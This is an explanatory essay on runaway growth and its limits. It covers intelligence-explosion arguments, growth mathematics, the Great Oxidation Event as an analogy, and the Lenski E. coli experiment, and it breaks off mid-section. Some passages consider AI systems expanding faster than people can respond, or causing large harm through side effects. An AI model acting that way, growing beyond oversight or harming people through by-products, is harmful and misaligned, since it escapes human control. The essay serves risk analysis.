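# Runaway growth in AI systems and the limits on it

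## Runaway growth and the argument from limits

In runaway growth, the more there is of something, the faster it increases. Bacteria in broth grow this way, as do epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In debates about artificial intelligence, the phrase refers to the possibility that AI systems could expand faster than people could respond to them. Several arguments that AI might cause a catastrophe depend on this possibility. The usual objection is that all growth ends. Hardly anyone denies this, but people disagree about whether it makes such a catastrophe implausible. That depends on how far the growth goes and what happens before it stops.

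The AI version of the idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also guessed that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost, so he saw no natural stopping point at the human level. He gave no equation for the explosion, and he mentioned nothing that would end it in his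 short passage on the subject.

Ability is only one thing that might grow. An AI system is a program, so the number of copies could also rise while each copy stayed as able as the first. The systems could also come to control more resources, such as chips, electricity, money and factories. These quantities depend on one another, since every running copy needs a chip, but they can grow at different rates. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, contrasts AI systems, which could run as millions of copies in parallel, with humanoid robots, which would take years to reach the millions even after someone had perfected the design. A limit on one quantity may therefore do little to hold back the others.

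Runaway growth can occur in a machine that has no desire to grow. An optimiser, meaning anything that steadily pushes some quantity up, can work by design, like a program with a goal, or by selection, like a reproducing microbe.

### Kinds of growth

Let N be the amount of the growing thing and t the time. In exponential growth, N rises by a constant percentage per unit of time:

dN/dt = kN

The solution is N(t) = N₀e^(kt), where N₀ is the starting amount and k is the relative growth rate. The doubling time, ln 2 / k, is constant, so a population that takes an hour to grow from one thousand to two thousand also takes an hour to grow from one billion to two billion.

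Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is still finite on any given date. Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the curve would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing stopped it, as with the equation dN/dt = kN². Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an AI system to reach infinity, and the equation must stop being accurate before the date on which it predicts this.

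Logistic growth has the stopping built in:

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. While N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At one hundredth of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen by just 1%. At half the ceiling it has fallen by half, and at K it reaches zero, so the curve is S-shaped. Measurements from the early part of the curve contain almost no information about K, which makes forecasting difficult.

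Raising the limit on exponential growth delays the end of that growth only briefly. Ten is about 2 to the power 3.3, so a limit ten times higher allows only about 3.3 more doublings. Albert Bartlett's *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* illustrates this with bacteria that double every minute and fill their bottle at noon. At 11:59, when the bottle is half full, they gain three empty bottles. This quadruples their space, but they fill all of it by 12:02. For the same reason, someone could predict fairly well when growth will stop and still have little idea of the final size, because an error of 3.3 doubling times in the date is a tenfold error in the size.

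### The bacterium and the Earth

A single *E. coli* bacterium has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁵ kg and, with plenty of food, doubles every 20 minutes. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, or 6 × 10³⁹ times as much. Since 2¹³² is about 5.4 × 10³⁹, the descendants of one cell would match the Earth's mass after about 132 doublings, which take 44 hours. In *Quiescence*, O'Farrell (2011) does a similar calculation over a longer period and finds that one day of growth would produce some 4,000 tonnes of bacteria. After three days, the bacteria would fill a volume larger than the solar system, and the edge of that volume would have to move outward faster than light.

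This has never happened, so some limit always acts, and it acts early. Usually the limit is food. *Survival Kinetics of Starving Bacteria Is Biphasic and Density-Dependent* (2015) describes how cells ordinarily use up their nutrients and then face long periods of starvation, and cites a survey suggesting that starving microbes dominate ecosystems. But a limit can pause a population without ending it. O'Farrell, a biochemist, says that because scarcity always comes, natural selection favours cells that can shut down, wait and resume growing when conditions improve.

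Still, the example encourages anyone inclined to dismiss runaway growth. Extrapolating from a well-fed culture predicts a planet's worth of bacteria by the second evening, but a real culture runs out of broth first.

### Why limits might hold AI back

Jeff Hawkins, the computer designer who founded Palm, has applied the same reasoning to computers that design computers. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online catalogue of objections and replies, quotes his remark that "Exponential growth requires the exponential consumption of resources", by which he meant matter, energy and time. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad, makes a much fuller case. Thorstad gives physical, economic and computational reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

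The physical limits are the most familiar. A circuit can take only so much power before it overheats. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, which leaves little room to shrink them further. Making more chips requires mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

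One economic limit is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Handing the work to AI researchers would not remove the difficulty, because they would be left with the same harder ideas to find.

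The computational limits apply to how much extra computing power improves performance. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without bound and the remaining tenth does not speed up, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. The slow tenth is a bottleneck, an input that holds back the rest because more of the other inputs cannot replace it. Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

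Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chip-makers kept doubling transistor counts despite the eighteenfold fall in research productivity, because they kept adding researchers and money. AI systems that could do research would be another way to add researchers, and whether they would outpace the falling productivity depends on numbers that the fishing-pond analogy does not provide. The chess result depends on the scale used. As Ord points out, the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure on which ability has grown exponentially. The evaluation group METR has one, the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete, and Ord describes its growth as exponential or perhaps faster. He also warns that it covers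 a narrow range of skills and could rise without limit in a system that still lacked other abilities, such as creativity.

Thorstad argues persuasively that people who predict an intelligence explosion need strong evidence that growth will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude. He does not say that an explosion is impossible. A catastrophe might require much less growth than an explosion would.

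### Two replies

One reply is that a ceiling exists but may be high. The catalogue that quotes Hawkins asserts without argument that physical limits "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system". Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the group labels a rough research note, tries to estimate how much effective compute could grow. Effective compute is the computing power available for AI, scaled up by how efficiently the software uses it. Better software might raise it by about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and better chip technology by about 6. Making more chips might add about 5 with energy captured on Earth, or 14 with the sun's entire output.

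The figure for chip technology has a fairly firm basis. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information, and it allows no more than about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per arithmetical operation, a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule. The software figure has a much weaker basis. Forethought assumes that a model needing 10²⁹ operations to train would learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than a human does over a lifetime, which leaves 5 orders of magnitude of room for improvement. It then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for possible improvements on the brain, and takes a midpoint.

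Even if the combined estimate for Earth, 23 orders of magnitude, is a million times too high, 17 orders remain. But effective compute is not the same as ability, so Thorstad's point about computing power applies here too. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, 12 orders of magnitude give twelve equal steps, and nobody knows how far twelve such steps would go. Ord also lists several ceilings below the physical ones. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may be missing for whole areas of skill, or the process may stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Physics alone therefore gives no reason to expect AI to stop near the human level, and if it does stop there, one of these lower ceilings will have to be the cause.

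The other reply works even with a modest ceiling, because growth may cause harm before it stops. If some level of growth, D, is enough to cause serious harm, a ceiling protects people only if it lies below D. If the ceiling is a hundred times higher than D, a logistic curve passes D with its percentage growth rate still at 99% of the original value, and levels off about six doublings too late. Ord considers a tenfold speed-up of AI research with no change in the shape of progress, and observes that it would pack a decade of advances into each year and bring many of the dangers of an explosion. Thorstad's nine-tenths bottleneck also allows a speed-up of up to ten times, so a bottleneck tight enough to rule out an intelligence explosion could still allow dangerous acceleration.

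### Ceilings and rate limits

A ceiling restricts how large something can get, while a rate limit restricts how fast it can grow. People who argue from limits often confuse the two. Ord points out that a ceiling flattens the growth curve into a horizontal line, a cap on the amount added per year turns it into a sloping straight line, and a cap on the percentage added per year holds it to an exponential. One likely source of rate limits is generation time, which is how long one cycle of a feedback loop takes, such as using one AI model to help build the next.

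For people trying to respond, the limit on the rate of growth can matter more than the ceiling. Forethought estimates the ceiling for software at twelve orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings. Reaching that ceiling would take 40 years at one doubling a year, long enough for researchers and legislators to see the early effects and act on them. It would take a little over three years at one doubling a month.

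Physical experiments are a good candidate for a rate limit, since greater intelligence doesn't make a cell culture grow faster or a materials test finish sooner. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) explored this with simulated agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents were more likely to pick a promising hypothesis, but every agent needed the same time to test it. An agent that always picked the best hypothesis available finished in 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit, and in 902 when a test took 100. Luuk built the fixed testing time into the model, so the simulation shows the consequences of that assumption but cannot confirm it. A real system might run thousands of experiments in parallel, or find quicker ones. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker for purely digital work,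 where a test may take seconds. It would therefore slow the writing of software less than the building of a chip plant.

A rate limit gives people more time to respond, which helps only if someone notices the growth and can do something about it. Otherwise, even slow growth can continue until its effects are large. Oxygen-producing microbes faced ceilings and rate limits like all other life, yet they changed the composition of Earth's atmosphere in the Great Oxygenation Event.

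## The Great Oxygenation Event: microbes that changed the atmosphere

For almost the first half of Earth's history, the air contained hardly any oxygen. About 2.4 billion years ago the level rose sharply and, after some early fluctuations, never fell back to its earlier level. The oxygen was a waste product of cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that get their energy from sunlight. Geologists usually call this change the Great Oxidation Event, though some write "Great Oxygenation Event".

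*The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021) lists several changes in the rock record that happened at about the same time. Older river sediments contain grains of pyrite and uraninite, minerals that oxygen breaks down, and younger ones do not. Red beds, which get their colour from rust, became common on land. Large iron deposits on the sea floor became rare, because iron stays dissolved in sea water only where oxygen is scarce. The most sensitive evidence is the disappearance of an unusual pattern of sulfur isotopes that forms only in air almost free of oxygen. Together these changes indicate that oxygen rose from less than a hundred-thousandth of its present level to between 1% and 10% of it.

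### A new source of electrons

Photosynthesis uses light to turn carbon dioxide into organic matter, and the reaction needs a supply of electrons. Early photosynthetic microbes took them from hydrogen, hydrogen sulfide or dissolved iron. These came largely from volcanoes and from hot springs on the sea floor, and there was never much to go round. Cyanobacteria, or their ancestors, evolved the ability to take electrons from water:

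CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

Here CH₂O stands for organic matter, and the oxygen is left over. The sea never runs short of water to supply electrons, so cyanobacteria could live in many places that had lacked a source of them. As with other microbes that have gained a new resource, their growth was then limited by a different shortage. *Exploring productivity hotspots in the Precambrian biosphere* (Stüeken, 2025) describes how nutrients, especially phosphorus and nitrogen, became the limit on life in the sea.

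The boom may have been brief. *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation* (Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the switch to water eventually raised productivity, the amount of organic matter that photosynthesis makes in a year, about a thousandfold. That is ten doublings, which even microbes that doubled just once a year could in principle complete in a decade. The atmosphere took at least thousands of years to change, so for nearly all of that time the cyanobacteria must have been close to their ceiling, on the flat part of the logistic curve, where productivity could rise only as fast as the ceiling did.

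### The oxygen budget

Oxygen builds up in the air only if production outpaces removal. Ward, Kirschvink and Fischer (2016), in *Timescales of oxygenation following the evolution of oxygenic photosynthesis*, start from the modern figures. The air today holds about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ moles of oxygen, a mole being about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Photosynthesis on land and in the sea turns about 105 billion tonnes of carbon into organic matter each year, after subtracting what the organisms burn for their own use. A mole of carbon weighs 12 grams, so this comes to 8.75 × 10¹⁵ moles of carbon, and each mole leaves behind one mole of oxygen:

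3.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 8.75 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4,300 years

Living things therefore produce as much oxygen as the whole atmosphere contains about once every 4,300 years. (The copy of the paper in Ward's thesis gives the yearly production as 8.75 × 10¹⁶ moles. This must be a misprint, since it would yield 430 years, and the authors state 4,300.)

The oxygen does not build up at this rate today, because animals and microbes eat nearly all the organic matter and use up as much oxygen as was released in making it. Only the organic matter that sinks into sediment uneaten, about 0.32% of the total, leaves its oxygen behind. With no other losses, this surplus would fill the atmosphere in 4,300 ÷ 0.0032 years, or about 1.3 million, which is still short by geological standards.

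The early Earth had other sinks for oxygen. The air contained methane and hydrogen, the sea contained dissolved iron, manganese and ammonia, and volcanoes and hot springs kept adding more. Iron was a small part of the total. Ward and colleagues assume up to 120 micromoles of dissolved iron per litre, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ moles in the whole ocean. Four moles of iron react with one mole of oxygen, so the iron could absorb about 4 × 10¹⁶ moles of oxygen, a thousandth of what the air holds now. If methane made up one part in a thousand of the atmosphere, it could absorb about nine times as much, or 1% of today's oxygen. Stocks of this size could not have delayed the change for long. A long delay would require something that kept replenishing the sinks or kept oxygen production very low.

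Ward and colleagues tested this with a model that starts with high estimates of these stocks and adds to them each year. They assumed that a shortage of phosphorus held marine photosynthesis to 10% of its modern rate, and that 0.32% of organic matter escaped decay, as it does today. Oxygen overwhelmed the sinks in about 57,000 years. About a century later, the air held enough oxygen to erase most of the sulfur pattern.

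The share of organic matter that escapes decay is the most uncertain number in the calculation. The share is 22% in Lake Matano in Indonesia, where the deep water is rich in iron and has no oxygen, as in the early ocean. Using figures from the lake, Ward and colleagues calculated 7,000 years. When they also cut photosynthesis to a twentieth of their original assumption, the result was 65,000 years. They concluded that any realistic combination would give at most a few hundred thousand years, and that cyanobacteria must therefore have evolved their new chemistry shortly before the air changed.

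### Phosphorus and the billion-year delay

Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, conclude instead that an earlier start to oxygen production meant a longer delay before oxygen built up in the atmosphere. Their model follows carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus through the air, sea and rocks from about four billion years ago to the present. In the standard run, microbes begin to produce oxygen 3.5 billion years ago, but it does not build up in the atmosphere until about 2.4 billion years ago. In runs where the microbes started late enough, it built up almost at once.

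The explanation is phosphorus, which every cell needs and which, unlike nitrogen, has no reserve in the air. In the model, phosphorus reaches the sea when rain and rivers wear down the continents, which were small at first and grew slowly as volcanic rock built up. Oxygen-producing microbes could transform the air quickly only if the Earth's surface already held about 20% as much available phosphorus as it does today. In the standard run, phosphorus passes that level about 3.25 billion years ago.

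In the model, microbes that start early must wait for slow accumulation to reach the 20% mark, and a feedback also makes their early start counterproductive. Photosynthesis in sunlit water produces organic matter, which contains phosphorus and sinks. The deep sea has no oxygen, so decay there is less complete, and about 6% of the sinking matter survives to carry its phosphorus into the sediment. Some of this sediment later becomes part of the continents. The phosphorus stays there because only weathering by oxygen-rich air can release it from the organic matter, and the air has no oxygen yet. The longer the microbes photosynthesize under these conditions, the more phosphorus they lock up and the less they have for growth.

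Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025), in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, call the resulting boost to productivity "(inadvertently) self-limiting". The model by Horne and colleagues also shows how one bottleneck can give way to another. Microbes can use nitrogen from the air only if they can "fix" it into a usable form. When the researchers ran the model without nitrogen fixation, the air stayed almost free of oxygen until fungi colonised the land, 750 million years ago. When they added it very early, photosynthesis increased, the microbes locked phosphorus away sooner, and the delay became longer.

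The exact numbers are uncertain. Horne and colleagues leave out phosphorus from hot springs and from the weathering of the sea floor, and they expect that including these sources would reduce the amount the continents had to supply. Geologists also disagree about whether phosphorus was scarce in the early ocean, and water without oxygen does not always trap it. Cañadas, Guilbaud and colleagues (2025), in *Archaean oxygen oases driven by pulses of enhanced phosphorus recycling*, studied sediments from the Red Lake area of Canada and found that iron-rich water tended to trap phosphorus, but that sediments rich in sulfide released it again and fed more photosynthesis. How strongly the ocean trapped phosphorus therefore depends on details of its chemistry that are hard to reconstruct.

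### Which account fits the evidence better?

Both teams assume that phosphorus was scarce, but their models also differ in how they treat methane. Ward and colleagues assume that sunlight destroys much of the methane without using up oxygen. Extra methane therefore shortens the delay in their model, from 57,000 years to 17,000 if methane accounts for 50% of decay rather than 10%. In Horne and colleagues' model, methane and oxygen destroy each other in the air while living things keep producing both. Soon after photosynthesis begins in their standard run, it makes oxygen about a hundred times faster than the Earth's interior supplies substances to absorb it, but this is not enough to change the atmosphere.

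Dating the first oxygen-producing microbes could settle whether they appeared long before oxygen built up in the air. Cañadas and colleagues studied sediments that are 2.93 billion years old. The chemistry of these sediments suggests that oxygen sometimes collected in patches of surface water, called oxygen oases, about 500 million years before it collected in the air. The team acknowledges that rapid burial makes some layers harder to interpret. Ward and colleagues argue that such early traces could come from other chemical reactions, or from fluids that seeped into the rock later. But similar traces, involving several different elements, have been found in South Africa and Australia, so a delay of hundreds of millions of years is more likely than not.

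Such a delay would not prove Horne and colleagues' explanation. In their standard run, phosphorus has passed the 20% mark by 2.93 billion years ago, so microbes that first appeared then would have changed the air almost immediately. Their explanation works only if the microbes appeared earlier or phosphorus built up more slowly.

Alternatively, the microbes may have been bad at photosynthesis. Grettenberger and Sumner (2024), in *Physiology, Not Nutrient Availability, May Have Limited Primary Productivity*, propose that the molecular machinery of the first oxygen producers was unstable, and that strong light and their own oxygen damaged it. Natural selection would then have improved the machinery over a geologically long period, until nutrients became the main limit. They present this as a hypothesis, based on evolutionary reasoning and genomic data. If they are right, the early limit was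 in the optimiser itself rather than in its surroundings, as a phosphorus shortage would be, and selection could gradually remove it.

Competition may also have held the cyanobacteria back. Olejarz and colleagues object that Ward and colleagues assume cyanobacteria would outcompete the older photosynthetic microbes. The older microbes usually dominate in sunlit, oxygen-free water today. Cyanobacteria could have been a minor part of life in the sea for a very long time, which would also fit the scattered early traces of oxygen.

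### Why the change was abrupt

The ozone layer is probably why oxygen levels jumped instead of rising slowly with production. Ultraviolet light splits water vapour in the lower atmosphere into fragments that help methane and oxygen react. While oxygen is scarce, below about a millionth of a bar (compared with about a fifth of a bar today), nothing blocks this light and the oxygen soon disappears. Once oxygen rises far enough, some of it forms ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light. The reaction with methane slows, oxygen lasts longer, and more ozone forms. In Horne and colleagues' model, the average lifetime of oxygen in the air increases about a thousandfold. The runaway ends at around a thousandth of a bar, when oxygen begins to react with rocks on land fast enough to hold the level down.

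There are thus two stable levels with an unstable range between them. Horne and colleagues find that the jump begins when

NPP / √(r − ΔC) > 6 × 10⁸

NPP is net primary productivity, r is the supply of substances that react with oxygen, and ΔC is the rate at which organic carbon accumulates in rocks. All three are in moles of oxygen, or the equivalent, per year. Because of the square root, cutting the net supply of reactive substances to a quarter has the same effect as doubling productivity. In the standard run, productivity is roughly steady for a billion years while the supply from the Earth's interior declines, and this decline eventually sets off the jump without requiring any growth in the cyanobacteria.

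Alcott, Mills and Poulton (2019), in *Stepwise Earth oxygenation is an inherent property of global biogeochemical cycling*, get a similar result from a different model. They reduced the supply of volcanic and other reactive gases smoothly, with no sudden event. When the supply fell below about 1.5 × 10¹³ moles of oxygen equivalent a year, atmospheric oxygen rose from 0.001% to between 6% and 25% of its present level.

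Competition between microbes could produce an abrupt change too. Older photosynthetic microbes needed dissolved iron, and oxygen turns dissolved iron into rust. In Olejarz and colleagues' model, f₁ is the supply of iron, f₂ the supply of phosphate and c the growth rate of cyanobacteria, all in scaled units. The older microbes can keep cyanobacteria out as long as

f₁ − f₂ > (c + 1)(c − 1) / c

In one example, c is 10 and f₂ is 80, so the older microbes lose their dominance when the iron supply falls below 89.9. What happens next depends on how quickly other processes remove oxygen. If they remove it quickly, the two groups coexist for a while and the change is gradual and reversible. If they remove it slowly, cyanobacteria take over suddenly, and their oxygen then destroys much of the iron that still arrives. In this example, the iron supply would have to climb back to about 98.8 before the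 older microbes could return. The oxygen is a waste product that helps cyanobacteria stay dominant, although they did not evolve to make it for that purpose.

### Collapse and extinction

Oxygen probably overshot during the event rather than levelling off smoothly, reaching anywhere from 1% to 40% of its present level and then falling before about 2.06 billion years ago. To look for a cause, Dodd, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*, measured phosphate trapped in carbonate minerals from fourteen rock formations on four continents. Phosphate tended to be higher in rocks whose carbon isotopes suggest rapid burial of organic matter, and therefore rising oxygen. During the main episode it was between 1.6 and 9.2 times as high as before or after, depending on the region. But in the largest group of rocks, the carbon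 measurements account for only about 5% of the variation in phosphate, or about a quarter once outliers are removed. The results are still direct evidence that the supply of phosphorus changed along with the oxygen.

Hodgskiss and colleagues estimated how far photosynthesis fell afterwards. Chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere leave oxygen gas short of a rare isotope, oxygen-17. Photosynthesis reduces this shortage by adding oxygen with the normal mix of isotopes, so a large shortage suggests weak photosynthesis. The team found a large shortage in sulfate about 2.02 billion years old, preserved in barite crystals from the Belcher Islands in northern Canada. Even if the amount of oxygen in the air had not changed, productivity must have fallen by more than 80%. The team thinks a tenfold fall is more likely, from about 60% of the modern level to 6%, and attributes it to a shortage of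 nutrients, most likely phosphorus. The fall took less than 39 to 90 million years, and productivity then stayed low for about a billion years.

The estimated size of the fall depends on assumptions about how much oxygen and carbon dioxide the air contained, and the estimated date depends on the team's inference that the sulfate came from older rocks beneath the crystals. But other deposits from the following several hundred million years show a similar shortage of oxygen-17, so a large fall seems likely. Hodgskiss and colleagues find that productivity fell further than in the greatest extinctions in Earth's history, though their comparison does not cover how many species died. Most of the growth in productivity may have been undone, but its main effect, the change in the atmosphere, was never fully reversed.

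Popular accounts often claim that the rise of oxygen also initially caused a mass extinction, because oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* (2022) calls this one of the most disastrous biological events in Earth's history. The article also claims that oxygen rose almost to its modern pressure, far above most estimates from the rocks. Direct evidence for or against the extinction is hard to find because, as Donoghue and colleagues note, microbes leave few fossils that anyone can interpret. A large extinction could therefore have left no clear trace.

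Living microbes provide only limited evidence of how many kinds died out when oxygen rose. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* (2022) reports that the oxygen-free parts of a modern spring contain a much greater variety of microbes than its oxygen-exposed water, and suggests that oxygen curtailed many ancient lineages. But the spring also shows that such microbes can survive where oxygen does not reach. After the Great Oxidation Event, the deep ocean stayed largely free of oxygen for well over a billion years, which gave them an enormous refuge. Oxygen probably drove many microbes out of surface waters, but nobody knows how many kinds it eliminated.

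There is better evidence that rising oxygen harmed the climate. It would have removed much of the atmosphere's methane, a strong greenhouse gas. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) describes several extreme ice ages at about this time, some of which brought ice close to the Equator. It was once hard to tell whether the ice or the oxygen came first, but recent work suggests the oxygen did. Ward and colleagues note that if oxygen rose within tens of thousands of years, the climate could have cooled too quickly to be offset by weathering, the slow process that normally stabilises Earth's temperature.

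*Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* (Algeo and Shen, 2023) describes a later case in which harmless-looking growth may have killed on a large scale. As plants spread across the land, their roots broke up rock and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. The nutrients fed blooms of algae, which used up the oxygen in the water as they decayed. Algeo and Shen think this explains two of the five largest extinctions of the past 540 million years, in the Late Ordovician and Late Devonian. The link is plausible but unproven, because the fossils do not yet show that an important new group of plants appeared immediately before each extinction.

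### What carries over to a designed optimiser

The Great Oxidation Event is a sound counterexample to the claim that a growing thing must be safe if it has a ceiling. The reason is easiest to see with a little algebra. Suppose a population has reached its ceiling K, each member produces an amount w of waste a year, and the surroundings can absorb an amount s a year. The waste then accumulates at a rate of

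wK − s

A ceiling prevents a build-up only if it is lower than s/w. If it is higher, waste keeps accumulating for as long as the population lasts, even after it stops growing. If s falls, as the supply of volcanic gases probably did, a population that was harmless for a billion years can become harmful without changing.

None of this requires a goal, so it applies to designed optimisers as well as evolved ones. Selection favoured cyanobacteria that reproduced well, and oxygen was a side effect. Some scientists argue that a kind of selection also acts on whole ecosystems or nutrient cycles, favouring those that keep the planet habitable. Donoghue and colleagues review this debate, including the objection that there is only one biosphere, so selection has no population of biospheres to act on. Either way, nothing suggests that cyanobacteria aimed to produce oxygen, even if they benefited from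 it. An AI system that ran a large industry could likewise do harm through a side effect unrelated to its goal, even if it used no more resources than its operators had planned.

The speed of the Great Oxygenation Event is not a guide to the speed of runaway growth in AI. Even the fastest plausible version of the event took thousands of years, and Ward and colleagues' main estimate is about ten times as long as recorded history. A civilisation that noticed the problem would have had plenty of time to act. The long delay that Horne and colleagues describe doesn't apply to AI either, because it depends on how evolution deals with a shortage. Evolution found ways around the shortages of electrons and nitrogen, but only by trial and error over vast periods, and it could not make the continents release phosphorus faster. A system able to plan might look for a substitute, recycle what it had or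 mine more. It would still face limits, but we can't infer how long they would hold it back from a billion-year wait for phosphorus.

The history of cyanobacteria shows that limited growth can transform a planet, but not how often this happens or how likely a particular AI system is to do it. All living things produce waste, and very few have changed the composition of the air.

People can also limit a by-product on purpose, which nothing alive 2.4 billion years ago could do. Donoghue and colleagues point out that governments have already worked together to control pesticides, heavy metals and radioactive pollution. Doing this in time depends on measuring the right thing. A count of cyanobacteria would have given little warning of the jump in oxygen, because their number may barely have changed beforehand. Comparing how fast they produced oxygen with how fast their surroundings could absorb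 it would have given a better warning.

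## Microbes that gained a new food source: a laboratory experiment and the end-Permian extinction

When cyanobacteria began to take electrons from water, they were no longer limited by a shortage of electron sources, and they grew until they ran short of something else. Geologists have to infer this from rocks, but biologists have watched a smaller change of the same kind in a flask, where they had set the limit on growth themselves.

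In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put a single strain of *E. coli* bacteria into twelve flasks to find out whether identical populations would evolve in the same way. The bacteria live in a weak glucose solution at 37°C. Every day, someone transfers 0.1 millilitres from each flask, or 1% of the population, into 9.9 millilitres of fresh solution, where the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out. At the start of the experiment, each flask held about 5 × 10⁸ cells by that point. This hundredfold growth takes about 6.6 doublings.

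The glucose supply therefore limits how large the populations can get, and the daily dilution holds them to an average of 6.6 doublings a day, however fast the bacteria could grow. It would take 132 doublings for one bacterium to reach the mass of the Earth, and the populations have now gone through more than 600 times that many. Barrick (2025) reports in *LTEE Updates* that the experiment resumed at 82,000 generations in September 2025, after a move from Texas back to Michigan State University, and reached 82,500 that November. At the usual pace it would pass 85,000 around the end of 2026.

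### Better bacteria, but no more of them

The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later, so they can make evolved bacteria compete against their ancestors. They mix the two strains in one flask and count each after a period of growth, using a harmless genetic marker that makes one strain's colonies red and the other's white. Relative fitness is the evolved strain's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. At a fitness of 1.5, the evolved strain doubles three times while the ancestor doubles twice.

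In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. Both curves flatten, but the first has a ceiling of about 1.70, while the second, a power law, keeps rising forever at a falling rate. The power law fitted the data better. When the team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately and the first curve underestimated it.

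In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues tested the curves again with more than 1,100 new competitions, using nine of the twelve populations. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9%, and the curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3%.

The gains are nevertheless shrinking fast. If the power law continues to hold, fitness would reach twice the ancestor's level after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years. It would double again by generation 420 million, some 170,000 years after the start. No feasible experiment could distinguish such a flat curve from one that stops at a distant limit. Lenski and colleagues conclude only that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time".

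The slowdown occurs partly because a helpful mutation tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fit. Helpful mutations also become rarer, like the fish in Thorstad's pond. *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (Couce, Limdi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of inserting DNA into every gene and found that beneficial mutations had dwindled over 50,000 generations.

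This improvement did not increase the number of bacteria. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, notes that evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, because the cells have become larger. In Kokko's example, the food supply can support two million individuals, half from an old strain and half from a new one with a 70% advantage. After a round of competition, the old strain falls to about 741,000 and the new one rises to about 1,259,000, but the total is still two million. Once the old strain has died out, each member of the new one only replaces itself on average.

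A limit on a population's size therefore doesn't have to limit how much its members improve. If AI systems had a fixed supply of chips, the number of copies might likewise stay constant while each copy became more capable.

### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Besides glucose, the solution in the flasks contains another possible food, citrate, a compound found in lemons. Each litre holds 139 micromoles of glucose and 1,700 of citrate. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate holds about twelve times as much carbon. It is there to keep iron dissolved. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces the high concentration to a recipe published in 1950 for a different kind of experiment. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell, but when oxygen is present it normally cannot bring citrate in from outside.

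In January 2003, one of the twelve flasks turned unusually cloudy. The researchers suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again, and a few days later it was about ten times cloudier than the others. Tests showed that the cells were *E. coli* descended from the flask's earlier population and were growing on citrate. A weak form of this ability had appeared by about generation 31,500. A stronger form then spread, and the population grew several-fold shortly after generation 33,000.

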